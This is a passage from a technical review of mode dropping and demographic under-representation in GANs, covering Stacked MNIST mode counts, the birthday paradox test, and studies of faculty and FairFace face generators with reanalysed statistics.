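The same method can get very different counts in different papers. *VEEGAN* (2017) reported 150 modes for its own method, 99 for DCGAN (an early GAN built from convolutional layers) and 16 for ALI. Three years later, Yu and colleagues measured 987 for VEEGAN and 956 for ALI. The older test's sample size explains little of the difference, since a mode at its proper frequency would still appear about 26 times in 26,000 samples. The larger change was the network, from a DCGAN generator to StyleGAN2.

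*PacGAN* supports the same conclusion. Its DCGAN covered about 79 modes on average, and letting the discriminator judge two images together raised the count to 1,000 in all ten trials. Yu and colleagues got 908 when they applied the same idea to StyleGAN2. In another of *PacGAN*'s experiments, a plain DCGAN covered about 79 modes with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size and 488 with one half its size. The number of modes a GAN covers therefore depends on its loss, architecture and network sizes together, so "GANs drop modes" is too coarse a summary.

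The classifier can also inflate the count. Tolstikhin, Gelly and colleagues (2017), in *AdaGAN*, found that some of their GANs drew digits so badly that the classifier labeled them at random, which filled all 1,000 modes. If those labels were uniformly random, the KL would look nearly perfect as well. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried discarding images the classifier was unsure about, but judged the fix too ad hoc.

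Classifier errors can hide a missing mode even when the digits are well drawn. Suppose the classifier reads each digit correctly 99 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine. If a generator never makes 777 but makes every other combination at the right rate, it will produce about 240 images of each of the 27 combinations that differ from 777 in one digit. The classifier will misread roughly seven of those images as 777, so the missing mode will count as covered.

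A covered mode may also contain very little variety. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes the loss of whole modes from collapse inside a mode, where many latent codes produce nearly the same image. A generator that drew every 7 with the same stroke could still score 1,000 on a mode count. Tolstikhin and colleagues noticed that their GANs produced too few digits with certain strokes (thick, thin, vertical or diagonal), and concluded that Stacked MNIST has more than 1,000 modes.

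### The birthday paradox test

Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to measure variety in faces, where nobody can list the modes. In a group of 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365, so the chance of at least one match is about one half. Conversely, if matches turn up in small groups, there cannot be many possible birthdays.

For a generator, the steps are:

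1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs. For faces, Arora and Zhang used the distance between pixel values.
3. Have a person look at those pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often a batch contains a duplicate.

A batch of s images has about s²/2 pairs. If the generator can make N different images, all equally likely, the chance that the batch contains no duplicates is about e^(−s²/2N). Arora and Zhang simplify this to a rule of thumb that if batches of size s often contain duplicates, N is around s².

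A DCGAN trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities, produced duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. Solving the exponential formula for a probability of one half gives a lower figure, about 115,000. At 640 faces the chance of a duplicate rose to 90 per cent, which implies about 89,000 by the same formula, fairly close to 115,000. ALI needed batches of about 1,000 for the same chance of a duplicate as the DCGAN had at 400, which implies about a million faces by the squaring rule. That is five times the size of the training set, but still few compared with the variety of human faces.

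These figures are upper limits, because a better program for detecting similar pairs could only find more duplicates. The training images nearest to the duplicates looked different from them, so the generators had not simply memorized the photographs.

The test measures concentration as well as variety. If a generator made one face 10 per cent of the time and a practically endless range of others, a batch of 20 would contain that face at least twice about 61 per cent of the time. Arora and Zhang accept this because they consider such a lopsided generator a failure anyway.

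They also ran the test on CIFAR-10, separately for each of its ten classes, with a GAN that generates images by class label. Every class has the same number of training images, but the batch size at which duplicates became likely ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. By the s² rule, the generator could make a hundred times as many distinct images of aeroplanes as of cars.

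#### Discriminator size

The theorem about limited discriminators shows that a small discriminator can fail to detect low variety in a GAN's images. To test whether this happens in practice, Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs on faces with eight discriminator sizes and kept everything else fixed. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. They suggest that getting past the plateau might require other changes, such as more layers.

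They call this a crude first test, and a later repeat gave mixed results. *PacGAN* ran the birthday test again on CelebA, with batches of 1,024 and three reviewers voting on each batch. The chance of a duplicate in DCGAN's output was 1 with the smallest discriminator, and 0.42, 0.86 and 0.65 with discriminators 4, 16 and 25 times that size. The smallest discriminator gave the least variety, but variety did not increase steadily with size after that. Having the discriminator judge two images together lowered the chance of a duplicate at every size.

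#### Why the test failed on VAEs

Arora and Zhang also tried the test on VAEs, though the theorem does not apply to them. They trained one on CelebA and picked out the most similar pairs from batches of 400 faces, but the eyes, hair and mouths were too blurry for a person to tell whether two faces were the same. The experiment therefore gave no evidence about whether VAEs cover more or fewer faces than GANs.

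*Learning Implicit Generative Models by Teaching Explicit Ones* (2018) trained a simple VAE on Stacked MNIST and judged its samples too poor to capture the data. The common claim that VAEs cover modes better than GANs rests mostly on the VAE objective, and these two tests add no evidence for it.

### Balanced classes of faces

Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, applied the idea of known, equally frequent modes to photographs. They took subsets of CelebA with equal numbers of images in each of four classes, for example men and women with open and closed mouths. They trained five GANs on each subset without labels, then used a classifier to sort the generated faces.

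All five GANs produced unbalanced classes from balanced data. ALI came closest to balance. DCGAN did fairly well on faces but badly on photographs of rooms, while WGAN, a GAN with a different kind of loss, did the reverse. The most common class often changed wildly during training, much as a collapsed generator jumps from cluster to cluster on the toy data.

The results also depended on how finely the researchers divided the images. With three kinds of room, the generated shares were relatively balanced, but with five, some kinds almost vanished. Similarly, a generator could keep the balance of men and women but not that of narrower groups of people.

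The classifier was 97.9 per cent accurate on sex and 93.5 per cent accurate on whether the mouth was open. Such errors can make a rare class look more common than it is, so the true imbalance was probably somewhat larger.

### GANs since 2025

Most of these results are from 2017 to 2020. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a simplified GAN called R3GAN that covers all 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST with a KL of 0.029. This is close to the best possible score. With 26,000 samples, even a perfect generator would score about 0.02, because random draws are never exactly even.

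Their main change is to the loss. Under the classic loss, the discriminator scores real and generated images separately, and a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past one boundary, wherever they land. R3GAN uses a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. Earlier work proved that this loss has no local minimum in which modes are missing. So a path to full coverage exists, but gradient descent may not find it, and Huang and colleagues prove that training with this loss alone does not always converge. They add two penalties that limit how steeply the discriminator's score changes, one around real images and one around generated ones.

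They tested the loss separately with a small network. With both penalties, the classic loss covered 693 modes with a KL of 0.927, and the relativistic loss covered all 1,000 with a KL of 0.078. With only the penalty on real images, training broke down under either loss. Only the loss differed between the first two runs, so they give unusually clear evidence that the loss affects mode dropping. This is consistent with Goodfellow's view that changing the divergence would not solve the problem, because the relativistic loss also changes what the discriminator compares.

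Huang and colleagues still write that "most GANs struggle to find all modes". Their comparison lists 940 modes for StyleGAN2 and 959 for WGAN-GP, a variant of WGAN, but several other models reach 1,000. One is VAEBM, which combines a VAE with a second model and has a KL of 0.087. Another adds a GAN-style loss to a relative of the diffusion model. It covers all 1,000 modes, but its KL is 1.49, so its images are only as varied as if they were spread evenly over 225 modes.

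Mode dropping is thus still common in GANs with the classic loss, but GANs no longer have to drop modes. Results are weaker on photographs than on digits. Recall is the fraction of real images that a model's samples come close to. On FFHQ faces at 256×256 pixels, R3GAN's recall is 0.49, against 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, R3GAN's recall at 64×64 pixels is 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models.

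Recall can fail to detect that a group has shrunk if the group hasn't vanished. *CADMA* (2026) took data with seven clusters and gradually moved generated points from six clusters into the seventh. Several recall measures stayed high even after most of the points had moved.

### From digits to people

The modes of Stacked MNIST are all the same size, so none is a minority. R3GAN covers every one, though each makes up only 0.1 per cent of the data, far less than the 4 per cent of FFHQ faces that raters labelled Black. But even a rare combination of digits consists of common parts, so a generator that has learned to draw a red 7 can reuse it in a hundred combinations. A minority group may be harder to cover, because its features may appear nowhere else in the data.

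*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* tested a case closer to that of minority groups by mixing 300 pictures of the digit 1 into 60,000 pictures of clothing. A single GAN trained on the mixture could still generate images close to a 1, so a mode with a share of about 0.5 per cent need not disappear. But this shows only that the mode was present, and digits are much more distinct from clothing than one group of people is from another.

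Nobody knows the modes of face data either. *VEEGAN* does not count modes on CIFAR-10 because a single class there, such as dogs, is too varied to be one mode. Similarly, counting "Black women" as covered once a model generates one such face would not measure the variety of those faces. The target for the KL divergence would also have to change from equal shares to each group's share of the training data, which is only an estimate.

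The birthday test doesn't require a list of the modes, but it can detect little about small groups. If 5 per cent of the faces in a batch of 400 belong to a minority, only 190 of the 79,800 pairs are pairs of minority faces. Even if the generator could draw just 1,000 different minority faces, the chance of a match among the 20 in the batch would be about 17 per cent. If the generator never drew the minority, the batch size at which duplicates appear would hardly change.

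## GANs trained on photographs of engineering professors

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain and colleagues studied how GANs represent minority groups in their training data. They trained GANs on photographs of engineering professors, most of them white men, and had people count the feminine and non-white faces among the generated images. Jain's master's thesis, *A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias* (2020), describes the same experiments in more detail.

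### The photographs and the raters

The team downloaded portraits from the engineering faculty pages of 47 US universities. A face detector discarded files that showed no face, and a person checked the rest. The team then cropped each photograph to the face, so that the discriminator could not learn from backgrounds, and shrank it to 64×64 pixels. This left 17,245 images.

Jain and colleagues trained a DCGAN three times, each from a different random starting point (seed) and for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. A revised version of the study added ProGAN, which starts by generating 4×4 images and gains layers as it learns to generate larger ones. The revised version's appendix also added WGAN and AdaGAN. Jain's thesis had left out WGAN because its images are poor, although it covers modes well.

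The raters were 132 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each saw 50 images from a single set, either the real photographs or one seed's output, plus two celebrity portraits with obvious answers. The team excluded 18 people based on their answers for the celebrity portraits, which left 25 to 30 raters per set. Each image's label was the majority vote.

The team also used Microsoft's Azure face classifier to classify gender in 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from each of five DCGAN seeds. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and sample sizes, and the p-values are from recomputed tests.

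| Group and labeller | Real photographs | Generated images | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, raters | 20% (10 of 50) | DCGAN 6.67% (10 of 150) | 0.003 |
| Non-white, raters | 24% (12 of 50) | DCGAN 1.33% (2 of 150) | below 0.0001 |
| Non-white, raters | 24% (12 of 50) | ProGAN 11.33% (17 of 150) | 0.014 |
| Feminine, Azure | 16.5% (165 of 1,000) | DCGAN 11.38% (569 of 5,000) | below 0.0001 |

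Under the (ε, δ) definition from *PacGAN*, DCGAN collapsed partially on non-white faces, with δ = 0.24 and ε = 0.013. Only two of its 150 images counted as non-white, so at least one of the three seeds produced none in its sample of 50. Jain suggests that one or two seeds may have missed the group entirely. This is possible, but a seed that generated non-white faces 1.33 per cent of the time would still have a 51 per cent chance of producing none in 50 images.

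The feminine share fell by two thirds in DCGAN's images according to the raters, but by just under a third according to Azure's classifier. Classifier errors, which inflate a small group's measured share, may account for part of the gap. If Azure were right 95 per cent of the time for both groups, the true share would have fallen from 12.8 to 7.1 per cent, a drop of 45 per cent. Azure's accuracy on blurry generated faces is unknown, so this correction is only an illustration.

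### Rechecking the statistics

The tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the real and generated images had the same group share. For ProGAN, the two samples together contain 29 non-white faces out of 200, or 14.5 per cent. With that common share, the difference between a sample of 50 and a sample of 150 has a standard error of 5.75 percentage points. The observed difference is 12.67 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.014, whereas Jain and colleagues report 0.001.

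Jain's thesis reports p-values of 0.0094 and 0.000087 for DCGAN's feminine and non-white shares. These almost exactly match the results of a test that treats the real shares of 20 and 24 per cent as known without error and the generated sample as 50 images. An ordinary two-proportion test, which allows for error in both shares and uses all 150 generated images, gives smaller p-values for DCGAN. This correction strengthens the DCGAN result but weakens the ProGAN one. The revised paper also calls a classifier comparison with a p-value of 0.09 significant, although the usual threshold is 0.05.

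All three rater comparisons rest on the same 50 real photographs. Twelve of those faces were non-white, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 37 per cent for the true share. ProGAN's 11.33 per cent would be a small drop from 14 per cent, but a loss of more than two thirds from 37 per cent. ProGAN's own interval, about 7 to 17 per cent, overlaps the interval for the real photographs, while DCGAN's, 0.4 to 4.7 per cent, does not. Labelling 1,000 real photographs would have narrowed the interval around 24 per cent to less than three percentage points on either side.

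The evidence that the two GANs differ is stronger than the evidence that ProGAN generates a smaller share of non-white faces than the data contains. One GAN generated 2 non-white faces out of 150 and the other generated 17 out of 150, a difference with a p-value of about 0.0002. This comparison doesn't depend on the 50 real photographs.

These tests all treat the 150 images as independent draws from one source, but the images come from three networks trained separately with different seeds, and one bad run could pull the average down. The p-values therefore understate the uncertainty.

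### Image quality and doubtful raters

The raters were less sure about the generated faces than about the real ones. They agreed confidently on which generated faces were masculine or white, but the number labeled feminine or non-white fell quickly as the team raised the number of votes required. For every generated image, at least three raters called the face mostly masculine and at least seven called it mostly white.

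Jain offers two explanations. The generator may draw convincing white and masculine faces but unconvincing faces of other groups, in which case the minority groups lost quality as well as share. Alternatively, raters may choose a default label when a face is unclear. Jain leans towards the first explanation because no more than four raters chose "neither" or "can't tell" for any one image. But raters who label unclear faces white and male by default would also rarely choose those options, so the votes fit both explanations.

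If raters do have such a default, blur alone could lower the measured share of a minority group. Cropping may have added to the problem. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Imagining an Engineer* (Jain, Manikonda and colleagues, 2018), the researchers widened their crops because tight ones cut off the hair, ears and neck, which they thought essential for recognizing gender, but the later study cropped exactly to the face.

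Skin colour is also hard to label. In the 2018 experiment, the raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.765 for gender but only 0.326 for skin colour, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most dramatic result in the later study, the fall from 24 to 1.33 per cent, therefore concerns the attribute on which the earlier raters agreed least.

### Mode collapse or unfinished training?

Jain and colleagues attribute the lost faces to mode collapse, reasoning that a generator can fool the discriminator more easily with common features than with rare ones. The thesis also argues that a discriminator that has seen few minority faces is worse at spotting fake ones, so it gives those fakes higher scores, and the non-saturating loss makes only very small corrections to the generator for images that already score well. This would explain why minority faces stay badly drawn. It is less convincing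 as a reason for their scarcity, since high scores should draw the generator towards such images.

The clearest evidence for collapse comes from a side experiment in the thesis that involved no people. Jain trained DCGANs on computer-made pictures of two objects, each a cone, cylinder or sphere in red, green or blue, for 81 combinations in all. She then sorted 1,000 images from each of three seeds by hand. When the training data held all combinations equally, the generators still made the most common one almost eight times as often as the least common. When some combinations were up to nine times as frequent as others in the data, the mismatch between the data and the output grew, and the rare combinations lost the most. The generator from one seed never produced 45 of the 81 combinations, and a single combination made up over a fifth of its output. Chance cannot explain so many missing combinations,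 because a generator that matched the data perfectly would miss no more than about four on average in 1,000 images.

DCGAN can drop rare modes when the data are skewed, and how much it drops varies from seed to seed. It is harder to tell whether this happened with the professors, because the training was short. Fifty passes through 17,245 photographs gave the discriminator about 0.86 million real images. The schedule in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which introduced ProGAN, uses about 7.2 million by the time the network has finished learning 64×64 images. DCGAN is a simpler network with no such schedule, but a generator whose training stops early may not have learned much beyond the typical face, which in this dataset is a white man's.

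The 2018 experiment trained a DCGAN for much longer, showing it 13,634 photographs of engineering and AI researchers over 925 epochs, or about 12.6 million images in total. Feminine faces fell from 16.67 to 5.08 per cent and non-white faces from 30.91 to 13.56 per cent. These percentages fit counts of 10 of 60 and 3 of 59 for feminine faces, and 17 of 55 and 8 of 59 for non-white faces, which give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.01. The feminine share fell by about 70 per cent, nearly the same as in the short runs, while the non-white share fell by 56 per cent, against 94 per cent in the short runs. Longer training didn't prevent the loss of feminine faces, though it may have prevented the near-disappearance of non-white ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different photographs and different raters.

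More epochs might not have helped a network trained on so few photographs. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) estimate that a modern high-resolution GAN usually needs 100,000 to a million images. With fewer, the discriminator memorizes the training examples, and its feedback is no longer useful to the generator. They trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ and tracked its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better). In every run, the FID improved at first and then got worse, and it began to worsen sooner when there were fewer images. As the discriminator overfitted, it came to rely on a handful of features, so the generator could ignore the rest.

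Their remedy is to distort images, both real and generated, before the discriminator scores them, for example by rotating them or shifting their colours. Each distortion is applied only part of the time, so that the generator can still learn what undistorted images look like, and the program applies them more often when it detects overfitting. This method gave good results with a few thousand training images. Maluleke and colleagues, in *Studying Bias in GANs*, later found that a StyleGAN2 trained this way generated images with roughly the same group shares as its training data.

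Architecture matters too. In the thesis, Jain calls DCGAN the state of the art for generating faces from random numbers, but ProGAN was already generating 1024×1024 celebrity portraits in 2017. Jain and colleagues at first set aside StyleGAN, saying that it combines input images, but it also generates faces from random latent codes and would have been a fair test.

ProGAN differs from DCGAN in its loss, its normalization and a layer that gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* tested these changes on stacked digits with a deliberately tiny discriminator. The original GAN loss covered about 31 of the 1,000 modes on average, and the full ProGAN method covered about 860. ProGAN's much higher share of non-white professors is consistent with this broader coverage.

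Together, the experiments are strong evidence that this DCGAN under-represented non-white faces and fairly strong evidence that it under-represented feminine ones. They do not isolate the cause, which would require holding the photographs fixed and varying the training length, the architecture and the balance of the groups one at a time. The shapes experiment varied the balance, but only for cones, cylinders and spheres.

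### Turning celebrities into professors

Jain also tested CycleGAN, which translates images from one collection into the style of another. It trains one generator in each direction, with a penalty if an image translated there and back doesn't match the original. Jain trained it for 200 epochs on 16,500 celebrity photographs from CelebA and 16,500 photographs of professors, then used it to translate the celebrity photographs into the style of the professor photographs. The model lightened the skin of people of colour, made women's faces more masculine, and left white men largely unchanged. It also added glasses and smiles and made people look older.

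Jain took no counts and acknowledges that the test cannot show whether CycleGAN amplified the skew in the professors' photographs or only reproduced it. Even a perfect translator would change some people's apparent gender, because CycleGAN's discriminator compares the translated faces with the professors' faces, so the translated set has to match the professors' group shares. If half the celebrities were women and only 20 per cent of the professors were, a perfect match would require making 60 per cent of the women look like men. The result illustrates well what happens to individuals when a model matches a skewed dataset, but mode collapse is not needed to explain it.

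The last case is a commercial product, Snapchat's "My Twin", a pair of lenses released in 2019 that make a selfie look more male or more female. Jain applied the female lens to photographs of 12 women, averaged the colour of a patch across the cheeks, and matched it to the nearest of 66 shades on a chart by the cosmetics company L'Oréal. The lens lightened the skin of five of the six women of colour by one shade and left one unchanged. Of the six white women, it lightened two, darkened two and left two unchanged.

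With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. If the lens treated both groups alike, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 per cent of the time. Snap has not published how the lens works, so it may not use a GAN. Jain presents the case as preliminary, but later papers have cited it less carefully. *Studying Bias in GANs* lists the lens as an example of what Jain and colleagues "demonstrated" about popular GAN models.

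## Racial shares in faces generated by StyleGAN2-ADA

Maluleke and colleagues tested whether a more modern GAN also reduces the share of groups that are already rare in its training data. They used StyleGAN2-ADA, the version of StyleGAN2 that Karras and colleagues built for small training sets.

A generator might copy a racial imbalance in its training photographs, exaggerate it at the expense of whichever group is smaller, or be biased against one group whatever its size. Copying would point to the photographs as the cause. Either of the other two would point to the algorithm or the way people use it.

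### The training sets and the labels

Raters labelled 69 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen FFHQ photographs as white, 4 per cent as Black and 27 per cent as neither. To test the effect of changing the racial balance, the team also built three training sets of 12,000 images each from FairFace, which has 108,501 faces with race labels. The sets were 80, 50 and 20 per cent Black, and the remaining faces were white. The team trained a StyleGAN2-ADA on each set at 128×128 pixels until it had processed 25 million images, or about 2,000 passes through the set.

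Fifty-nine Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 images from each generator as Black, white, neither, or impossible to determine. Three workers answered each question, and hidden test questions, each asked twice, screened out careless workers.

For larger samples, the team trained a classifier on FairFace's labels to sort faces as Black, white or neither. It matched FairFace's labels on 84 per cent of the 1,000 photographs, compared with 76 per cent for the raters, which is unsurprising given its training. At that error rate, a true share of 4 per cent would appear as about 11 per cent if the mistakes fell evenly on the wrong categories. The classifier is therefore better for tracking a trend than for measuring FFHQ's Black share.

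### Group shares in ordinary samples

The team compared the shares of Black faces among those that the raters labelled Black or white. Leaving out the other faces raises FFHQ's share from 4 per cent to 4/(4 + 69), or 5.5 per cent.

| Training set | Black share in training | Black share generated, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |
| FairFace, 20% Black | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
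| FairFace, 50% Black | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, 80% Black | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |

Each racial group's share of the training data lies within the interval around its share of the generated faces, so Maluleke and colleagues conclude that the generators preserve the racial make-up of their training data.

The size of the loss this rules out depends on the size of the group. For a share p measured in n images, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. With p = 0.04 and n = 1,000, that is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured 4 per cent is compatible with a true share of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. The share of Black faces could therefore be up to 30 per cent lower in the generator's output than in its training data and still produce that result. FFHQ's own 4 per cent adds to the uncertainty because it also comes from only 1,000 images. With two samples of that size,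 the comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if the share fell to about 1.9 per cent.

The experiment rules out a collapse. The width of the FFHQ interval implies that the raters found about 41 Black faces in the 1,000 generated images. They would have found two or three if the loss had been as severe as the loss of non-white professors in Jain and colleagues' DCGAN.

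The FairFace sets provide a stricter test because the minority makes up 20 per cent. The lower end of the interval is 17.6 per cent for the Black minority and 18.5 per cent for the white one, so either group was underrepresented by at most about an eighth.

The widths of these intervals imply that only about 650 to 700 of each FairFace generator's 1,000 images entered the calculation. The raters put the rest under "neither" or "cannot determine", although the training sets contained only faces labeled Black or white. The result therefore describes only the faces that were clear enough to classify as Black or white. The team also trained only one network per dataset, so the intervals do not account for differences between training runs, which were large in Jain's experiment with cones and cylinders.

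### Truncation

Applications and demonstrations often use truncation, a change to the sampling step that gives cleaner and less varied images. In StyleGAN it works as follows:

1. The program draws a latent code z from a bell curve.
2. A small network inside the generator converts z into a second code, w, which controls the face.
3. The program moves w towards w̄, the average of these codes: w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).
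4. The rest of the generator draws the face from w′.

The truncation level, ψ, sets how far each latent code moves toward the average code. At 1 the code does not move, at 0.5 it moves halfway, and at 0 every image is the same average face. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2026) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as common choices.

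A simplified model shows why truncation reduces a smaller group's share by a larger proportion. In the model, one direction in the code space separates two groups, and the codes follow a bell curve along it. A group with 4 per cent of the faces occupies the tail beyond 1.75 standard deviations. At ψ = 0.75, a code must start beyond 2.33 standard deviations to end up in that tail, and only 1 per cent of codes do. At ψ = 0.5, it must start beyond 3.5, and about one in 4,300 does. A group with 20 per cent of the faces would fall to 4.6 per cent at ψ = 0.5. Two equal groups would stay equal because the boundary between them passes through the average.

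A single direction in StyleGAN's latent space carries much of the information about race, although the space is more complicated than this. *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) used a linear classifier to find such a direction for each group. Adding a group's direction to the latent codes steered StyleGAN towards that group and greatly reduced its tendency to generate white faces.

The measurements match the pattern of the simplified model. The raters labelled 4 per cent of the FFHQ generator's faces as Black without truncation and 0 per cent at ψ = 0.5, while the white share rose. The team then ran the classifier on 10,000 images at each of eleven values of ψ from 0 to 1. As truncation became stronger, the generator trained on 80 per cent Black faces moved towards producing almost only Black faces. Truncation therefore reduces the share of whichever group is smaller. Maluleke and colleagues found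 that a balanced training set lessens this effect, but even a balanced set cannot remove it, since at ψ = 0 every image shows the same face.

The loss comes from sampling. Truncation doesn't change the trained network, so the generator that made no Black faces at ψ = 0.5 makes them again at ψ = 1. A count of zero in 1,000 images doesn't prove complete absence at ψ = 0.5 either, since a true share of 0.3 per cent would give that count about one time in twenty. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) describes a method that searches for latent codes that give unusual images. The results include Black, Indian and Asian faces as well as very young and very old ones, which shows that a trained GAN can generate such faces but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

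Raters preferred faces generated with truncation at ψ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7 per cent of comparisons. A developer who chose the truncation level by raters' preferences would therefore pick the one at which Black faces disappear.

Researchers who use StyleGAN to make test images have to correct for the racial imbalance. For *Capturing variability in children's faces*, the first author generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces at ψ = 0.75 and filtered them by hand to get 80 to 100 children in each of five perceived racial groups. Cuellar and colleagues generated 50,000 StyleGAN3 faces at ψ = 0.7 and drew balanced samples from them to test face recognition software.

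A classifier trained on FairFace labelled 73 per cent of the StyleGAN3 faces as white and 5 per cent as Black, although the simplified model predicts a Black share of only about 0.6 per cent at ψ = 0.7. Truncation may have a weaker effect in practice than the model predicts, or the classifier may have mislabelled some faces as Black. Cuellar and colleagues did not run the same classifier on FFHQ or on untruncated faces, so their figures cannot show which explanation is right.

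### Perceived quality

To compare quality, Maluleke and colleagues showed raters pairs of faces, asked which face was more likely to be fake, and counted the other as preferred. Raters made 9,000 comparisons for each pair of FairFace generators. They preferred the mostly white generator to the mostly Black one 53.9 per cent of the time and to the balanced one 52.0 per cent of the time. They preferred the balanced generator to the mostly Black one 51.0 per cent of the time. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the last preference could be due to chance.

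The FIDs were 5.60 for the mostly white generator, 5.63 for the balanced one and 5.68 for the mostly Black one. These scores are too close to show a difference in quality. Each score also covers a generator's whole output, so it could miss a problem confined to one group.

The team next ranked 3,000 generated faces with a Bradley-Terry model, which scores images so that the higher-scoring of two is more likely to win a comparison. Of the 25 highest-ranked Black faces, 19 came from the mostly Black generator. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 18 came from the mostly white generator and none from the mostly Black one. After the team corrected for how many faces of each race a generator makes, being in the majority still helped at the top of the ranking, but the advantage had vanished by the top 500, roughly half of the faces of each race.

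Maluleke and colleagues describe this result in two ways. They write in one passage that quality rises with a race's share of the training data, whatever the race, and in another that this holds only for white faces, while the quality of Black faces stays constant. The second description fits the whole ranking better, though the first fits the top of it.

White faces also ranked higher overall. They made up 48 per cent of the top quarter of the ranking and 15 per cent of the bottom quarter. Part of the reason may lie with the raters or the photographs, because the same preference appeared when the team compared real FairFace photographs. The percentages for generated faces in this table come from the published counts of comparisons between two faces from the same generator:

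| Source of the faces | Comparisons of a white and a Black face | White face preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, 20% Black training set | 1,173 | 60% |
| Generator, 50% Black training set | 2,193 | 60% |
| Generator, 80% Black training set | 1,458 | 55% |
| Real photographs | 1,700 | 55% |

Raters' preference for white faces was as large among real photographs as among images from the generator trained on mostly Black faces, and about half as large as among images from the other two generators. Raters favoured the balanced generator's white faces more than they favoured white people in real photographs, even though it was trained on equal numbers of Black and white faces. StyleGAN2-ADA may generate slightly worse Black faces than white ones from the same number of examples, or raters' bias may grow when they doubt that an image is real.

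Maluleke and colleagues do not claim to know the cause of the preference. The photographs of Black people may be of lower quality because of how cameras or sensors handle darker skin, or good photographs of white people may be easier to collect. Raters may also favour faces of their own race, but the team recorded no information about the raters. In another task, raters judged whether single images were real or fake. Among the images they judged real, the ratios of Black to white faces were 0.26, 1.1 and 3.8, close to the training ratios of 0.25, 1 and 4. Neither group's faces were noticeably easier to spot as fakes.

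Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found a much larger racial gap when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with StyleGAN2 faces. Participants judged white generated faces to be human 69.5 per cent of the time and non-white ones 50.5 per cent of the time. For real photographs the figures were nearly equal, at 52.2 and 51.3 per cent. Miller and colleagues suggest that the mostly white training data made the white generated faces look especially average and therefore realistic.

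But non-white generated faces passed as human about as often as real non-white faces did, so the result is better evidence that the white faces were unusually convincing than that the minority faces were poorly generated. The experimenters had also removed faces with obvious flaws, so the result is weak evidence of how often the generator fails. The effect may not extend beyond StyleGAN2. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that participants could tell real faces from faces made by a diffusion model with better-than-chance accuracy.

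### Repeats and challenges

*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to repeating the StyleGAN2-ADA experiment. It examines 634,320 faces from a StyleGAN2-ADA trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. The study's classifier labelled 11.5 per cent of the training images and 12.2 per cent of the generated ones as Black. The Asian share stayed at 4.4 per cent, and the Indian share fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent.

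The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This GAN took a person's identity as an input, and the dataset contains 60 images per identity, so the list of identities largely determines the racial shares. Women's share still fell, from 44.8 per cent to a reported 39.5 per cent. The published shares of men and women total 106 per cent, so one is a misprint, and the true figure for women may be 33.5 per cent. Some of the fall could come from the sampling, if the women in CASIA-WebFace have more photographs each than the men, but Huber and colleagues suspect that the generator favours the majority gender.

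They also measured two datasets from DiscoFaceGAN, a GAN trained on FFHQ that takes separate inputs for identity, expression, pose and lighting. The Black share was 10.7 per cent in FFHQ and 10.4 and 9.9 per cent in the generated sets, but the share of people over 60 fell from 4.0 per cent to 0.6 and 0.2 per cent. A GAN can thus keep one small group while almost losing another. The age classifier is only about 60 per cent accurate, and the design of DiscoFaceGAN may also have contributed, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a fall.

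Huber and colleagues report 10.7 per cent for FFHQ, far above the raters' 4 per cent. Their classifier was 91 per cent accurate on a balanced test set. If its errors were spread evenly across the wrong groups, it would put about 6.5 per cent of faces in a group that makes up 4 per cent of the data, which explains less than half of the difference. The classifier also had to assign every face to one of four groups, with no option for unclear faces. Group shares from different labelling methods are therefore not comparable, and showing amplification requires using the same labeller for the training data and the generated faces.

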